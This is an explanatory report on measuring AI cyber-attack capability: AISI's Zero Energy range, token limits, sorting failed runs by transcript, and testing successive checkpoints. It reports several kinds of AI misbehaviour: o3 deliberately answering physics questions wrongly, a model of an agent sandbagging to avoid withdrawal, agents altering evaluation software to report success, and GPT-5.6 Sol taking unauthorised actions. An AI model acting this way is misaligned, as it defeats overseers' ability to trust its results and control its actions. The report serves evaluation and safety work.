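Progress has been faster than this forecast. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the earlier trend, though it couldn't tell whether they marked a new one. The newer checkpoint's observed odds of success on The Last Ones were 3.5 times the older one's, a gain that the forecast implied would take more than eight months. In less than a year, Anthropic's models went from solving 22 of 39 Cybench puzzles within 30 tries to solving a set of 35 on every attempt.

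### Zero Energy

The largest change came on a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes this range as a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The model has to find its own route to administrative control of the company's research systems. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs from AISI's technical report.

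| Model | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer.

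Luck is unlikely to explain the difference between Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally good models would produce a split this clean about one time in 364.

Twelve successes in 12 runs support only a success rate above about 74%, the lower end of the 95% interval. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower end is 72% if its twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short, is excluded, and 62% if that run counts as a failure. Showing a rate above 90% would take 36 straight successes and cost about $6,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. Showing a rate above 99% would take 368 straight successes and cost about $62,000.

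OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September, and AISI recorded no mixed results on Zero Energy in between. A developer that planned to start preparing once a few runs succeeded would have had no time. The earlier warning came from an easier range, where another company's model had succeeded in some of its runs about five months before.

The test conditions limit what the result shows. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security team to notice and respond to attacks. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network, though without login details. AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation,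 and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

AISI still considers the successes support for OpenAI's finding that both Astra models are at the Critical level. But they show reliability only from a favorable starting point, and a model that had to break in from outside might do worse. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

### Failures at the token limit

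Sol's failures on Zero Energy are weaker evidence than Astra's successes. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. When a run stops at its limit, testers don't know whether it would eventually have succeeded. Statisticians call such runs censored, like a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 73 million, the same model would have scored about 6 of 12 instead of 12 of 12. A tester who saw only that score might have concluded that the model was unreliable.

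On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt, so it had the skill to do that task reliably and needed only a larger token budget.

Larger token budgets also help on the ranges, where AISI's limit is 100 million tokens, and they help recent models most. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which each doubling of the budget, up to 50 million tokens, improved performance by about the same amount. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 5 to 10 million.

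A failure at the token limit shows that the attempt would have needed more tokens than the limit allowed. That matters if attackers couldn't afford more, but a median run costs $168, which is little money for a criminal group. It is therefore hard to defend 100 million tokens as the most an attacker would use.

The software around a model, called a harness or scaffold, can matter as much as the budget. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between Claude Mythos and the other models. Failures like these can turn into successes within days, without any new model.

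### Sorting the runs by their transcripts

How soon a model will become reliable depends on why its runs fail. The pass/fail score doesn't show this, but transcripts often do.

| What the transcript shows | Is skill missing? | What could remove the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows a wrong idea to a dead end while its tools work | yes | a better model or expert help |
| A tool breaks, software is missing or the grader makes a mistake | not necessarily | a repaired test |
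| The model is still making progress at the token limit | unclear | a larger budget |
| The model refuses, or quietly stops trying | not necessarily | removing or bypassing safeguards |
| The model fails on purpose | not necessarily | methods that reveal hidden ability |

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. Of the seven failures, two are tool faults, one is a refusal, two stopped at the token limit while making progress, and two are dead ends. Leaving out the faults and the refusal gives a success rate of 3 in 7, or 43%. If the two runs that hit the limit would have succeeded with more tokens, the rate is 5 in 7, or 71%. Only the two dead ends would need a better model or an expert. If all seven failures were dead ends at the same step, 30% would be a fair estimate of the model's success rate, and testers would have less reason to expect a quick improvement.

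Faults in the test setup are common. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of all failed tasks. In one case, researchers raised a cybersecurity score by 10% just by installing missing software packages. In another, a scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. AISI underestimated models on a cyber test because it counted refusals as failures. Some models refused openly, and others stopped engaging without explanation.

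Kirgis and colleagues also examined a customer service test, the airline version of τ-Bench, which has 50 tasks. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed or that better models failed more often than weaker ones. They used these patterns to write criteria for AI reviewers, then checked every task by hand. Half of the tasks were flawed. Nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

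Part of this increase was inevitable, because removing tasks that models fail always raises the average, and the two figures imply a pass^5 of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks. The reason for leaving those tasks out is the specific error that the researchers found in each one. AI reviewers alone would have removed too many valid tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 that the manual check had cleared. If a developer wants to know whether a model is dangerous, removing valid tasks could make the model look more reliable than it is.

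#### Deliberate failure

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to identify. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. Sandbagging leaves much less evidence when the model doesn't write down its reasoning.

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, look for evidence in the order of a model's scores. In their mathematical model, an agent wants to do dangerous things and takes a series of tests. If its total score reaches a limit, the testers withdraw it. If it stays under the limit, it can act freely afterwards. The value of its best strategy is the reward it collects during the tests plus

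(chance of staying under the limit) × (time after release) × (reward per step)

When the time after release is long, the agent does best by giving up points during testing. In one simulation with 50 tests and a limit of 1,000 points, an agent that always took the most dangerous action would reach the limit at about the 13th test. The best strategy was to take that action for the first 5 to 10 tests and mostly hold back afterwards. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test to distinguish this pattern from a lack of ability, but they tried it only in simulations.

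Their method suits a long session in which the model can keep track of its score, but it is less useful for threshold tasks, where each run starts fresh. A model with no record of its earlier runs can't start failing after a set number of successes. It could still fail on purpose at random, and a tester who saw only the results couldn't tell these failures from genuine ones. Testers with access to a model's weights can try making small random changes to them. Earlier research found that this can improve the scores of models that researchers had prompted or trained to underperform.

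#### Successes that don't count

Removing only the mistaken failures would bias the success rate upward, so testers also have to remove successes that came from cheating. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that copied a bug fix from a later version of the code or changed the evaluation software to report success. OpenAI reports that while GPT-5.6 Sol was looking for a way in during an AISI range test, it took two actions that AISI had not authorized.

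Zero Energy's configuration error is harder to judge. The models carried out real attacks, but on an easier problem than AISI had intended. The best response is to keep the successes, describe the conditions accurately and repeat the test with the error fixed.

### Abilities that stall

Some partial abilities don't become reliable in the next model. In Irregular's challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evading detection and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%. Between the same two models, the score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%, and the score for simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%.

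Other scores rise slowly. CyScenarioBench, another Irregular test, measures how often models complete an attack from start to finish. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 16.6%, Mythos Preview at 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 at 36.7%. Mythos 5 appeared two months after Mythos Preview and had about 1.4 times the odds of success, which is close to the pace that AISI's 4.7-month doubling time implies. OpenAI's models improved faster on Irregular's long attack scenarios, from 27% with Sol to 59% with Astra, so the pace also depends on the developer.

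Progress in one skill can also hide a lack of progress in another. Epoch AI found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning known flaws into working attacks. It found weaker evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws, partly because companies had also started spending more on looking for them. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

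Reliable success on a range may not carry over to a network with active defenders. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance of catching an intruder in each hour of an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours, and an attack that long would go unnoticed about 20% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's was 42.6 hours, and an attack that long would go unnoticed about 1% of the time. The two models had nearly identical success rates on the range, but the faster one would be about 18 times as likely to finish before being caught. Both would have better odds if they could do some of the work on the attacker's own machines.

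The choice of examples also makes progress look faster and smoother than it is. People remember tests like Zero Energy, while a score that stays at 52% attracts little attention. Chance adds to the effect. Suppose two equally good versions of a model each make ten runs at each of ten tasks, with a true success rate of 50% on every task. The newer version has a 76% chance of beating the older one on at least one task by three or more successes, the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview. A report covering only that task would seem to show rapid progress.

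### Testing successive checkpoints

Developers could measure how long partial success lasts by running successive checkpoints of a model on the same tasks, with the same tools and token budget. Many already save and test checkpoints during training. They would have to choose the tasks before seeing the results and keep any on which progress stalls. Otherwise the study would include mainly tasks on which the model quickly became reliable.

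Ten runs per checkpoint would be enough to detect only large changes. Under Fisher's test at the usual 5% level, they would detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to 90% about two thirds of the time, but a rise from 30% to 60% only 12% of the time. Detecting the smaller rise 80% of the time would take about 50 runs per checkpoint. At the cost of a Zero Energy run, that is about $8,400 per checkpoint, which a large developer can easily afford.

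Testers should also rerun an older checkpoint whenever they improve the tools or raise the token limit. If its score rises too, the new setup explains part of the gain. If only the newer checkpoint improves, the model has probably become better, or better at using the higher token limit. Recording how far each run gets would also help, because failing at a different step each time is a different problem from always failing at the same step.

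The most useful measurement would be the time between the first verified success on a task and a 90% success rate. If that time were usually shorter than a developer needs to prepare stronger safeguards, the developer would have reason to start preparing after the first success. If it were usually much longer, the developer could wait for the next checkpoint's results, as long as the failures came from a lack of skill and the model was not already in use with a larger budget or better tools.
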